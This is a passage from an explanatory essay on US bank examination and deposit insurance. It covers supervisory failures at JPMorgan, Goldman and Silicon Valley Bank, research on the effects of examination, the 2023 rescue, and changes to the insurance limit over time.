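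The Senate report blamed both JPMorgan and the OCC. JPMorgan left data about the portfolio out of reports to the OCC and did not fully answer its questions. But the bank's routine reports included the breaches of risk limits, and the OCC failed to investigate them. In 2010, the OCC had also criticized the office for documenting its investment decisions poorly, but it didn't make sure the bank fixed the problem. Examiners who receive daily reports can easily overlook an important one, especially from an office that is supposed to be investing spare cash safely.

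JPMorgan still made a large profit in 2012, and the next year it paid about $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators. The loss never threatened the bank or the insurance fund, so the case is a fairly weak test of whether examiners can keep a bank from failing. But the examiners did badly at spotting a dangerous business.

### The Segarra recordings

After the crisis, the New York Fed hired more specialists to work inside the largest firms. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of compliance experience, joined its team at Goldman Sachs in 2011. According to ProPublica, the New York Fed fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded 46 hours of conversations, and extracts became public in 2014.

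The best-known extracts concern Goldman's deal with Banco Santander, a Spanish bank whose regulators wanted it to hold more capital. Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares for a fee and return them after a few years, which would help Santander announce that it had met the requirement early. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* quotes Michael Silva, the senior Fed official at Goldman, calling the deal "basically window dressing". This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* includes him calling it "legal but shady".

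Examiners noticed that the deal documents required Goldman to notify the Fed and get its "no objection" before closing. Naked Capitalism (2014) reports that the deal had already closed. According to Fortune's *How Wall Street Defies Regulation* (2014), the examiners questioned Goldman about it, then mostly congratulated themselves on having put the firm "through their paces". Segarra complained that information at the Fed "just ends up in a vacuum".

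It isn't clear what the examiners should have done. The deal was legal and posed little risk to Goldman's safety, and the capital in question belonged to a bank that European regulators oversaw. The missing notice was a better reason to act, because a firm that ignores a small condition without consequences may ignore a larger one.

Segarra concluded that Goldman did not have an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and said the New York Fed fired her for refusing to change that finding. The New York Fed denied this. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts, and that Segarra had applied to work there three times without success. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014, ruling that the whistleblower law didn't cover her complaint, so no court decided whose account was correct.

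The recordings cover one team for a few months, and Segarra chose when to record. But they are unusual evidence, because outsiders almost never hear examiners talking among themselves. One colleague told her that work on the JPMorgan team was held up because a senior official wanted all the information before letting examiners proceed. Beim's report had described a similar problem more than two years earlier.

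### What happens when examiners come more often

Case histories probably make supervision look worse than it is, because investigations and Senate hearings focus on failures, not on banks that tightened their lending after an examiner complained. Statistical studies can include those banks, but examiners spend more time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make them look like the cause of the trouble. To avoid this, the studies need cases where one bank got more supervision than another for some reason other than risk.

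Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu, in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2014), used the rule that lets small, healthy banks wait 18 months between examinations instead of 12. For years the limit was $250 million in assets, and banks just above and just below it are otherwise much alike. Rezende and Wu found that more frequent examinations led to fewer overdue loans, smaller loan losses and higher profits. This is good evidence that examinations help small, healthy banks, but it doesn't directly show whether they help at a large bank's trading office in London.

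*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, looked at larger banks. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks concentrates on the largest institutions in its district, so a bank that ranks near the top in one district may get more attention than a bank of the same size in a district with many bigger ones. The study confirmed this using records of supervisors' working hours. It then matched these top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts and found that the banks with more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and suffered less in downturns. The banks with more attention did not grow more slowly or earn less.

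That last result matters because bankers often argue that close supervision makes them lose business. However, the study matched banks only on measurable characteristics, and being the most important bank in a region may encourage caution for reasons other than supervision. The very largest banks are also hard to match.

### What happens when stricter examiners arrive

Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues used these rotations in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two treat the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. While federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital relative to their risks.

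So the result of an examination depends partly on who conducts it. The stricter examiner isn't necessarily right, but states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid from the 2008 crisis. The study attributed the leniency partly to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and partly to smaller budgets. It found no evidence that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

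Surprise inspections in Italy show more directly what banks hide. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2021), by Andrea Passalacqua, Paolo Angelini and colleagues, compared banks that the Bank of Italy inspected with similar banks that it could have selected but didn't. After an inspection, banks reclassified more of their existing loans as bad. The borrowers had not suddenly become less able to repay, so the banks had been understating their losses. They then lent less for a while and shifted new lending from weak firms toward more productive ones. Most of the inspected banks were small and local, and checking whether a loan is bad is easier than judging a new trading strategy.

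*Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, found that supervisors' ratings identified most failing American banks in advance with high accuracy. To measure the effect of strictness, the study compared banks that faced tougher and milder supervisors during the 2008 crisis for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition. Tougher supervisors made banks admit more losses and pay smaller dividends, and closed failing banks sooner. This reduced the cost to the FDIC but also temporarily reduced lending.

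That fits Washington Mutual only in part. Its examiners saw the weakness early, but its rating did not fall to 3 until February 2008. Most banks that fail are small, and closing a small bank with bad loans is much easier than confronting a giant one that is still profitable.

### What the private information adds

The 2026 study of Federal Reserve ratings by Beyhaghi and colleagues comes closest to measuring what examiners learn. It compares each holding company's actual rating with the one that public data would predict. The gap between the two was about 12% smaller when the examination was off-site, and about 15% smaller when the bank's headquarters was more than 50 miles from the Fed's office. The study's explanation is that examiners with less access learn less, so they stay closer to the public figures.

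But a gap may have causes other than knowledge. An examiner who has lunch with a bank's managers every week may rate the bank differently from what its public figures predict because of what the managers have shown her, or because she has come to like them. The study also found that an examiner who had been one grade tougher than predicted in the past was about a quarter of a grade tougher in the current examination, so some of the gap reflects personality. Ratings were also more lenient before crises and stricter afterward, the reverse of what would restrain banks during a boom.

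Tough ratings seem to change what banks do. When a rating was one grade worse than predicted, the bank's assets were about 6% smaller a year later than they would otherwise have been. Its loans fell by about 2 percentage points as a share of assets, and its equity rose by 0.3 points. After a rating one grade too generous, bad loans rose by about 0.1 points. Part of the slower growth could come from the hidden problem the examiner found, rather than from the rating. A poor rating also blocks many acquisitions, so some of the effect is close to automatic.

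Examination probably makes ordinary banks safer, based on evidence from several countries and research methods. No study of the permanent examiner teams at the eight largest banking groups has a good control group, because all eight have a team. The evidence on those teams is mainly accounts of individual cases, and the best documented ones are discouraging.

### Remedies for capture

Some examiners are consistently more lenient than others, so the New York Fed's five-year limit on postings at least keeps the same lenient examiner from staying at a bank indefinitely. But examiners need time to learn a company the size of JPMorgan, and the 2011 reorganization shows how much an agency can lose by moving many people at once. Staggering the moves would reduce that loss.

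Moving teams out of the banks' offices may weaken their friendships with bank staff, but it has a similar drawback. If Beyhaghi and colleagues are right about why off-site ratings stay closer to public data, the teams lose some of the private information that justifies having examiners. Their results can't separate the two effects.

Cooling-off periods are meant to keep examiners from going easy on a bank that might later hire them. In 2004, after the OCC's chief examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job there, Congress barred senior examiners for one year from working for a bank they had recently overseen. The evidence for this fear is weak. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of banking regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) and found that more of them left for banks when enforcement was intense. This suggests that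 banks mostly hire them for their knowledge of the rules. The finding doesn't rule out favors in individual cases, and a one-year ban is a small enough burden to be worth keeping.

Cross-bank reviews can expose one unusual bank, but they are less useful when every bank is making the same mistake. In 2006, comparing Washington Mutual with other big mortgage lenders might have reassured examiners, because many of those lenders were lowering their standards too.

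The evidence is better for sending in a second examiner from elsewhere. State-chartered banks reported more of their bad loans when it was federal examiners' turn to inspect them, and savings and loans around Dallas stopped adding risk when supervisors arrived from other districts. The second examiner needs to be able to enter without the first one's permission, which the FDIC could not do at Washington Mutual.

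The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the OCC's defenses against capture in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). It found useful policies but also weaknesses in how the OCC documented supervisory decisions and managed conflicts of interest. Good records let an outsider see later whether a manager removed a concern that an examiner had raised. The GAO assessed whether the OCC had sensible safeguards and followed them, but not whether those safeguards made banks safer.

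Tarullo doubts that more procedure will solve the problem. The heads of an agency can't easily tell whether an examiner is judging a bank well, so they add rules and reviews to keep control. These can burden banks with pointless demands and discourage examiners from using their judgment, which is the main reason to have examiners. He expects supervision to fail badly from time to time even under leaders who believe in it, and thinks AI may eventually be the best hope of improving it. Some procedures are still worth having. After Washington Mutual failed, the inspectors general's one new recommendation to the OTS was to keep its own list of the problems it had told banks to fix.

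## The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023, after customers tried to withdraw about 85% of its deposits in two days. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own supervision that April. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve also released many of its examiners' normally confidential letters to the bank. Tarullo describes the official reports on this and two other bank failures that spring as an unprecedented look into the supervision of relatively large banks.

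### How the bank became fragile

The bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General wrote the review, as it must when a bank the Fed supervises fails and costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. Investors were putting huge sums into start-ups, which kept the cash at the bank until they needed it. A company that had just raised $20 million would have $19.75 million above the $250,000 insurance limit. At the end of 2022, 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry.

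The bank put much of the new money into Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities, increasing its holdings from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. The borrowers were almost certain to repay, but many of the bonds would not mature for years, and the price of an old bond falls when new ones pay more interest. Tarullo gives the portfolio's average duration as 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates reduced its value by about 6.2%. That is a loss of nearly $8 billion on $125 billion of bonds, or half the bank's capital.

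Short-term interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. Long-term rates rose less, but enough to increase the bank's unrealized losses from $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later, more than its $15.5 billion of capital. It was in much the same position as the savings and loans of 1980.

Most of the loss did not appear in the bank's reported capital. The bank had classified most of the bonds as "held to maturity", and accounting rules let a bank ignore price changes on bonds it intends to keep until the borrower repays. This is reasonable if the bank can wait that long. Higher interest rates can also help such a bank, because it earns more on new loans while paying depositors little. Silicon Valley Bank's solvency therefore depended partly on whether its depositors stayed. If they did, it might earn back its losses over several years, but if they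 left, it would have to sell the bonds. Tarullo cites an estimate that at market prices the bank's capital was about minus $3 billion.

Many customers were already withdrawing money in 2022, because new investment in start-ups had slowed and they were spending their savings. By December, $49 billion of client money had gone. The bank's managers made things worse. They began removing its hedges, contracts that protected it against rising interest rates, because they were more worried that rates would fall and reduce its income. When a model showed that the bank had exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, they changed the model to assume that depositors would stay longer. They also left the post of chief risk officer empty from April to December.

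On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by Friday. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost an estimated $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were unusually quick because many shared the same investors, who could warn a whole group of companies at once, and because the news spread on social media. California's banking regulator closed the bank before 9 a.m. on Friday, according to MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

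### What its examiners did

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco examined the bank, usually together with the California regulator.

| Date | The bank | Its examiners |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Relies on deposits from venture capital and private equity firms | Issue a finding on liquidity, but rate liquidity 1 and the bank 2 overall |
| 2020 | Passes $100 billion in assets in December | Cancel five examinations during the pandemic |
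| May 2021 | Is approaching $161 billion in assets | Again rate liquidity 1 and the bank 2 overall |
| November 2021 | Has unrealized losses of about a tenth of its capital | Issue six findings on liquidity and postpone the yearly ratings |
| May 2022 | Has begun removing its hedges | Issue urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Falls $18 billion short in its own 30-day liquidity test | Lower liquidity to 2 and the overall rating to 3 |
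| November 2022 | Has unrealized losses larger than its capital | Issue a finding that its interest-rate models are unreliable |
| March 2023 | Fails | Are still drafting a memorandum of understanding |

Until mid-2021, a team for regional banks oversaw Silicon Valley Bank, with only about three examiners dedicated to it. The team's recommended hours came from a computer model, which for 2020 gave a total of 3,920, including 50 for liquidity. Federal Reserve officials told the Federal Reserve OIG that the model had been designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and one interviewee called its recommendations "a detrimental handcuff". The team spent 6,872 hours in 2020, more than recommended but fewer than in 2019, when the bank was much smaller.

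The team also commonly measured the stability of a bank's funding by its "core deposits", which included large uninsured checking accounts. Silicon Valley Bank looked safe by that measure.

The Federal Reserve assigns larger teams to supervise banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank passed that size in December 2020, but officials waited to move it to a larger team until its four-quarter average also passed $100 billion, in June 2021. The new team was not fully staffed until 14 months later, in August 2022, and over that period the bank grew from about $161 billion in assets to $211 billion. Staff were wary of appearing to apply large-bank rules before the bank legally had to follow them.

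While it was still recruiting, the new team found serious problems that the old one had missed. In autumn 2021 some examiners wanted to lower the bank's ratings, but their colleagues had rated it satisfactory in May, and officials decided to wait about six months and gather more evidence. The ratings came out in August 2022. This case suggests that a second team's opinion may be slow to take effect because the new examiners have to justify both their own judgment and the change from the old one.

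Other Federal Reserve staff, who watched for risks across many banks, understood the danger better. In June 2022 they listed Silicon Valley Bank among the banks with the largest unrealized losses, and warned that such banks might have to sell bonds at a loss if deposits left. Yet in August the bank's examiners wrote that its holdings of cash and safe bonds offset some of the risk of its rapid growth. In mid-February 2023, staff told the Federal Reserve's governors that the bank's unrealized losses had reached 110% of its capital in September 2022. Early in March the Federal Reserve reported to Congress that banks were strong (Schneider, 2023, *SVB collapse puts Fed's faith in a strong, low-risk financial system*).

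The secrecy of bank ratings also kept Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive on the board of directors of the San Francisco Fed. After deciding to downgrade the bank, officials considered removing him from the board, but they feared that this would reveal the confidential rating. The board has no part in supervision, and the inspector general heard of no improper influence.

Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington reviewed the San Francisco Fed's supervision of banks. According to the Federal Reserve, they rated its oversight of large banks "Strong", the top grade, for 2022 and said the Silicon Valley Bank team had demonstrated superior ability. They had apparently been impressed by the team's careful work on the bank's management, which was also where the team had focused its attention.

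### Why the bank could not borrow

The Federal Reserve's discount window is meant for runs, but Silicon Valley Bank was unprepared to use it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank had pledged little collateral in advance and had not made a test transaction. It couldn't quickly move its bonds to the Federal Reserve from the institutions holding them. It also hadn't signed up for a separate Federal Reserve facility that lends cash overnight against bonds.

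Examiners had known about this weakness since November 2021, when they found that the bank's emergency funding plan had many deficiencies, including too little testing of where the money would come from. The bank had only partly corrected these deficiencies when it failed 16 months later.

Better preparation to borrow probably wouldn't have saved the bank. It had $98 billion of held-to-maturity bonds at the end of 2021, and a year later such bonds were worth about $15 billion less. Even if the bank had pledged all of them, it could have borrowed perhaps $80 billion at market value, far less than the $142 billion its customers wanted to withdraw. It could have pledged loans as well, but lenders discount those. The Federal Reserve judged that readiness to borrow would likely not have prevented the failure but could have made it more orderly.

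The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation concludes from the failure that the Federal Reserve must be ready to lend to solvent banks with adequate collateral. This advice is sound in general but would have been hard to apply to Silicon Valley Bank. The bank met its capital requirements on paper but was insolvent at market prices, so a lender would have had to decide overnight which measure to use.

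### Did examiners see the problems and fail to act?

The GAO and the Federal Reserve both concluded that examiners had found serious problems but did not get the bank to fix them in time. According to the GAO, examiners had raised concerns as early as 2018 but never took enforcement action, and the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating concerns were often unclear.

In February 2021 examiners told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped the idea. After the 2022 downgrade, officials planned a broader memorandum. The San Francisco Fed, two divisions of the Federal Reserve Board and the California regulator all had a say in it, and it was still a draft more than seven months later.

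Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, though no written policy required this. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called these conclusions the review's most interesting and most nebulous. Another reason for caution is that Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review, which partly blamed a change of culture under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. The law firm Davis Polk points out in *Silicon Valley Bank failure* that the inspector general did not blame that change and was harder on the supervisory staff. Tarullo adds that supervision fell short over several years at all three banks that failed that spring, under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties.

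The delays were long but not unusual. The six liquidity findings had been open for 16 months when the bank failed, roughly the average time that large banks in New York had needed to close theirs a decade earlier. That pace is tolerable for replacing a computer system, but it was far too slow for a bank that was losing deposits every month.

Timing also affected how much pressure examiners could apply. After the August 2022 ratings, the bank no longer counted as "well managed", so the Federal Reserve restricted it from buying other financial companies. By then the bank was shrinking, and the restriction can't have troubled its managers much. In February 2021, when examiners considered lowering the management rating and decided against it, the bank was growing fast and planning to buy a private banking business.

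Fixing the open findings might not have saved the bank, which weakens this diagnosis. About half of the 31 findings concerned computer systems, data security and outside vendors, and the bank could have corrected all of those and still failed on the same day.

### Did they look at the wrong things?

Tarullo argues that examiners focused on how the bank managed liquidity risk and paid little attention to how much liquidity it had. The Federal Reserve OIG reached a similar conclusion about interest rate risk. This emphasis explains the record of 2022 better than slow enforcement does.

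From July 2022, the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of the withdrawals predicted by its own stress test. It immediately fell short, and by the end of August the gap was about $18 billion. Managers called the shortfall "operational", meaning that the bank owned enough bonds but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly. Examiners accepted this description, but a bank that can't raise cash in a run has the same problem even if it owns enough bonds. The bank's own 90-day test also showed a gap of about $23 billion, which even the managers considered real.

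In October 2022 the bank changed the assumptions in its liquidity stress test, which reduced the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion. Examiners knew about the changes and planned to look into them during a 2023 review of several banks. Tarullo writes that "a redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine".

Only one of the 31 findings dealt with interest-rate risk, and it called for better models. None required the bank to do anything about its bonds. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they raised them only as advice. The new team proposed an in-depth review of interest-rate risk, then gave priority to governance and internal audit and scheduled the review for May 2023, two months after the bank failed.

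The earlier team saw that risk management was weak but kept giving the bank good ratings because it was profitable and had plenty of liquid assets. The later team made nearly the opposite mistake, working on the bank's management while its financial results deteriorated.

Still, examiners had good reason to care about process. The bank's managers relied on faulty models and believed that rising interest rates would help the bank, so better models might have prompted them to act earlier. But when examiners find that a bank's model is unreliable, they also need to work out roughly what a reliable one would show. That was simple in this case, because the bank published the market value of its bonds and the size of its capital, and its regulatory filings included an estimate of its uninsured deposits.

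Silicon Valley Bank's failure is an awkward case for the usual argument for examination, which is that examiners find what outsiders can't see. Examiners did learn a great deal about the bank's directors, auditors and models, but the two facts that mattered most were public.

### Did looser rules leave them little to enforce?

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required stricter standards for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In a 2019 rule, the Federal Reserve applied lighter standards to many of these banks, with long transition periods. It had already raised its own threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in July 2018, which delayed closer oversight of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

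In *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors* (2025), Greg Feldberg, Carey Mott and Jill Cetina blame the rules. The case for their view is that examiners can't easily demand more of a bank than the written rules require, particularly when their superiors have just relaxed those rules. Binding requirements would also have given examiners something firmer to point to than their own judgment.

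Under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of the required assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The bank would also have faced a Federal Reserve stress test sooner. Its first was due in 2024.

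The old rules would also have reduced the bank's reported capital, but only by $1.9 billion, because they counted losses on bonds a bank might sell but not on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. The bank's losses on the bonds it planned to hold were $15.2 billion. A bank could therefore have met the old capital rules without counting most of its losses. The review also acknowledged that the bank might have limited its size or foreign business to avoid some of these requirements.

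RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would likely have made the bank more resilient. That seems about right. A liquidity shortfall of 9% would have forced the bank to act in 2022, and a smaller shortfall might have frightened fewer depositors. But the rule was designed for 30 days of stress and could not have withstood a run that took a quarter of deposits in one day.

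Examiners also didn't enforce a binding rule. The 30-day shortfall they accepted as operational was apparently a violation, and the review said they should have ordered the bank to correct it at once. They could also have cited the bank for having no chief risk officer, but chose not to because it was looking for one. So the loosening did more harm by delaying the large-bank team and discouraging examiners than by leaving them without rules to enforce.

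The GAO identified two other gaps in the rules, both unrelated to the 2018 changes. First, prompt corrective action depends on reported capital, which looked healthy at Silicon Valley Bank. The agencies had considered adding other triggers but never did, according to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Measures based on uninsured deposits or the market value of bonds would have been more useful here than reported capital. Second, the Federal Reserve lacked enforceable standards for governance and risk management. The GAO thought this might have delayed stronger action, according to RegReport's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024).

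Some critics outside the government blame the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the review should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases instead of the 2018 law. The increases did cause the losses, but they affected every American bank, and Silicon Valley Bank held almost six times as large a share of its assets in held-to-maturity bonds as its peers did.

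### Was the run simply too fast?

An examiner could have done very little on March 9. The bank lost more deposits in a day than Washington Mutual had in two weeks, and supervisors were left asking what else it could pledge as collateral.

However, the bank took more than a year to become that vulnerable. In November 2021, when the new team delivered its liquidity findings and put off the ratings, the unrealized losses were about a tenth of the bank's capital. By the end of September 2022, they exceeded it. The delay lasted for most of the period when the bank could have reduced its risk cheaply by keeping its hedges, selling some long-term bonds at a small loss or raising capital from investors who were not yet alarmed.

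Examiners needed to notice that a bank with 94% uninsured deposits, most of them from a single industry, depended on keeping its depositors' confidence. They could have noticed this without predicting how quickly depositors would leave. The inspector general reported that neither the managers nor the supervisors appreciated this risk, and both seemed to assume that loyal customers would stay.

When Tarullo asked a former senior supervisor what had gone wrong, the answer was "Everything." But Tarullo warns that people who know a bank failed will judge every earlier decision harshly, and that similar decisions at banks that survived never come to light. The official reports also contain little about arguments among the supervisors, so it's often impossible to tell whether an examiner in San Francisco missed a problem or raised it and lost the argument.

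### Signature and First Republic

Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed on March 12, had many of the same weaknesses. Its assets grew by 134% from 2019 to 2021 and Silicon Valley Bank's by 198%, while those of the median bank in a group of 19 peers grew by 33%, according to the GAO summary in beSpacific's *Bank Regulation* (2023). Signature also relied heavily on uninsured deposits, many of them from cryptocurrency businesses.

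Signature Bank's examiners, who worked for the FDIC, were no faster than Silicon Valley Bank's. By March 2023 they hadn't finished the paperwork for their 2022 examination. They had considered stronger action in 2022, but it would not have taken effect until the second quarter of 2023. GAO's *March 2023 Bank Failures* reports that the FDIC lowered Signature's rating on March 11, the day before the bank closed.

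The FDIC was both the insurer and the main federal examiner of Signature Bank, so it could examine the bank whenever it chose, without the permission from another agency that it had needed at Washington Mutual. It also stood to lose billions, yet it still acted too late. Giving the insurer access may be necessary, but it clearly isn't enough to ensure that the insurer acts in time.

First Republic Bank in San Francisco failed on May 1. Its share of uninsured deposits and its interest-rate risk were lower than those of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, but higher than the average bank's. Tarullo thinks it might well have survived if the other two had not failed first. If so, poor supervision of two banks helped to bring down a third, and preventing such damage to other banks is much of the reason for supervising any bank closely.

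### The rescue

When Silicon Valley Bank closed on Friday, its uninsured customers, many of them companies with staff to pay, did not know how much they would get back or when. The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lose money. A systemic risk exception lets the FDIC protect those depositors if the Treasury secretary decides that the usual approach would seriously harm the economy or the financial system. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve must both recommend using the exception.

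On Sunday, March 12, the government announced that all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would get all their money, because officials believed that leaving uninsured depositors unprotected would lead to more runs. Depositors had access to their money on Monday. The government did not protect shareholders.

Even without a rescue, the uninsured depositors would probably have recovered most of their money. In May 2023 the FDIC estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its fund about $16.1 billion. The bank still had roughly $115 billion in uninsured deposits after Thursday's withdrawals, so if those depositors had borne the whole loss, they would have recovered about 86 cents on the dollar. This figure is rough, since the bank's assets might have sold for less in a wider panic. But it shows why running made sense, since customers who got their money out on Thursday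 were sure of the full dollar, while the rest had to hope for a rescue.

The Federal Reserve also opened the Bank Term Funding Program, which made loans of up to a year to other banks. Jones Walker's *How Does the Federal Reserve Board Bank Term Funding Program Benefit Community* explains the program's most unusual term, that the Federal Reserve valued bonds used as collateral at their face value. A bank that owned a bond with a face value of $100 and a market price of $85 could borrow $100 against it, while an ordinary secured lender would lend at most $85. The bank could then pay its depositors without selling the bond at a loss. If the bank failed, however, the collateral would be worth $15 less than the loan.

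The Federal Reserve's new lending program accepted only bonds that a bank already owned on March 12, to stop banks from buying cheap bonds and borrowing against their full face value. Wolf Street's *Fed Loaned $160 Billion to Banks and $142 billion to FDIC* (2023) put first-week borrowing at about $12 billion from the new program and $153 billion from the discount window, where the Federal Reserve also accepted bonds at face value. The program stopped making new loans in March 2024.

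The measures seem to have worked. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the week after the failures and stabilized the week after that, though GAO said it was unclear what would have happened without them. The measures did not save First Republic, because the government's guarantee covered only deposits at the two banks that had already failed.

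By law, the banking industry has to repay what the insurance fund spends under the systemic risk exception. The FDIC imposed a special charge of about 13.4 basis points a year on each bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion, so small banks paid nothing. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits paid about $134 million a year on top of its usual premiums.

### What the rescue did to the exchange

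Until March 2023, people with deposits above the insurance limit had a reason to choose their bank carefully. That month, the government guaranteed all deposits at two badly run banks that examiners had failed to make safer. It did so because it feared the consequences of leaving large depositors unprotected, and anyone with a large deposit can now reasonably expect it to do the same again for the same reason.

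This adds to moral hazard. A company with $20 million in one bank has less reason to spread its money across several banks or read its bank's financial statements, and a risky bank can attract such deposits more easily. The practical loss of discipline may be small, though, because depositors provided little of it at Silicon Valley Bank. They had strong reason to watch the bank, but they largely ignored the risk for a year, until March 8, and then rushed to withdraw their money within hours.

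Basing the special charge on uninsured deposits made some sense, because banks with many of them had benefited most from stopping the panic. But the charge did not depend on how carefully each bank had managed its risks, so a bank that had kept its hedges paid the same rate as one that had removed them. In that respect the charge resembled the flat premiums that Congress abandoned in 1991.

The Federal Reserve also changed its side of the exchange. It had traditionally lent against the market value of collateral, which gave banks a reason to avoid assets that might lose value. For a year it lent against the face value of bonds instead, which most helped the banks that had bought too many long-term bonds.

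The government did not require stricter examination in return for any of these benefits. Banks could borrow under the new program without accepting new limits on their interest-rate risk, and the government had no time to negotiate any over a weekend. The government had been in a much stronger bargaining position in 2021, when Silicon Valley Bank was growing, wanted to make an acquisition and still had most of its capital.

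## How lasting the exchange has been

Since federal deposit insurance began in 1934, Congress has never lowered the coverage limit, and federal examiners have never stopped inspecting banks. By that measure, the exchange has lasted more than ninety years. Congress sets the coverage limit by law, but the banking agencies decide much of what examiners do, and they have cut back a good deal of that work since January 2025.

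### The insurance limit

| Date | Limit per depositor | Rough value in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| January 1934 | $2,500 | $60,000 |
| July 1934 | $5,000 | $120,000 |
| 1950 | $10,000 | $135,000 |
| 1966 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| 1969 | $20,000 | $175,000 |
| 1974 | $40,000 | $260,000 |
| 1980 | $100,000 | $390,000 |
| 2008 | $250,000 | $375,000 |

Every change to the deposit insurance limit has been an increase, although inflation reduces the limit's real value between increases. The $100,000 limit set in 1980 had lost more than 60% of its purchasing power by 2008, and that year's increase roughly restored its 1980 value. The present limit has lost about a third of its value since 2008.

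Congress raised the deposit insurance limit in 2008 as a temporary crisis measure, then made the increase permanent in 2010. It let a larger crisis benefit expire. From late 2008 through the end of 2012, the government provided unlimited insurance for checking accounts that paid no interest, which businesses use heavily. That coverage had a set end date, and Congress did not extend it. Lowering the permanent limit would be much harder, because a majority would have to vote for it.

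The Main Street Depositor Protection Act would restore part of the lapsed coverage. The FDIC would set a limit for these accounts between $250,000 and $5 million, WZTV reports. The bill's sponsors, Republican senator Bill Hagerty and Democratic senator Angela Alsobrooks, first wanted $20 million and later $10 million, according to American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try*. Money reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a frequent critic of banks, want to raise the limit substantially. The sponsors introduced the current Senate version in March 2026, and wtfvote.us' *Main Street Depositor Protection Act* (2026) lists no action on it beyond referral to committee. Even with a $5 million limit, a start-up with $20 million in one bank would have $15 million uninsured and a strong reason to join a run on the bank.

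Banks may also soon pay less for their insurance. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting premiums because its fund was healthy (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). The same day it proposed reducing the plans that big banks must prepare for their own failure.

### The record of examination

Congress has been much less consistent about how often examiners must visit. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 required at least two examinations a year. Congress later let the comptroller skip some of them, and in 1980 the same law that raised the insurance limit to $100,000 let the comptroller decide how often to examine national banks. After the bank failures of the 1980s, the 1991 reform required yearly examinations but allowed 18 months between them for healthy banks with less than $100 million in assets. Congress has since raised that threshold in steps to $3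 billion. So legislators, as well as the agencies, have loosened this part of the exchange at times.

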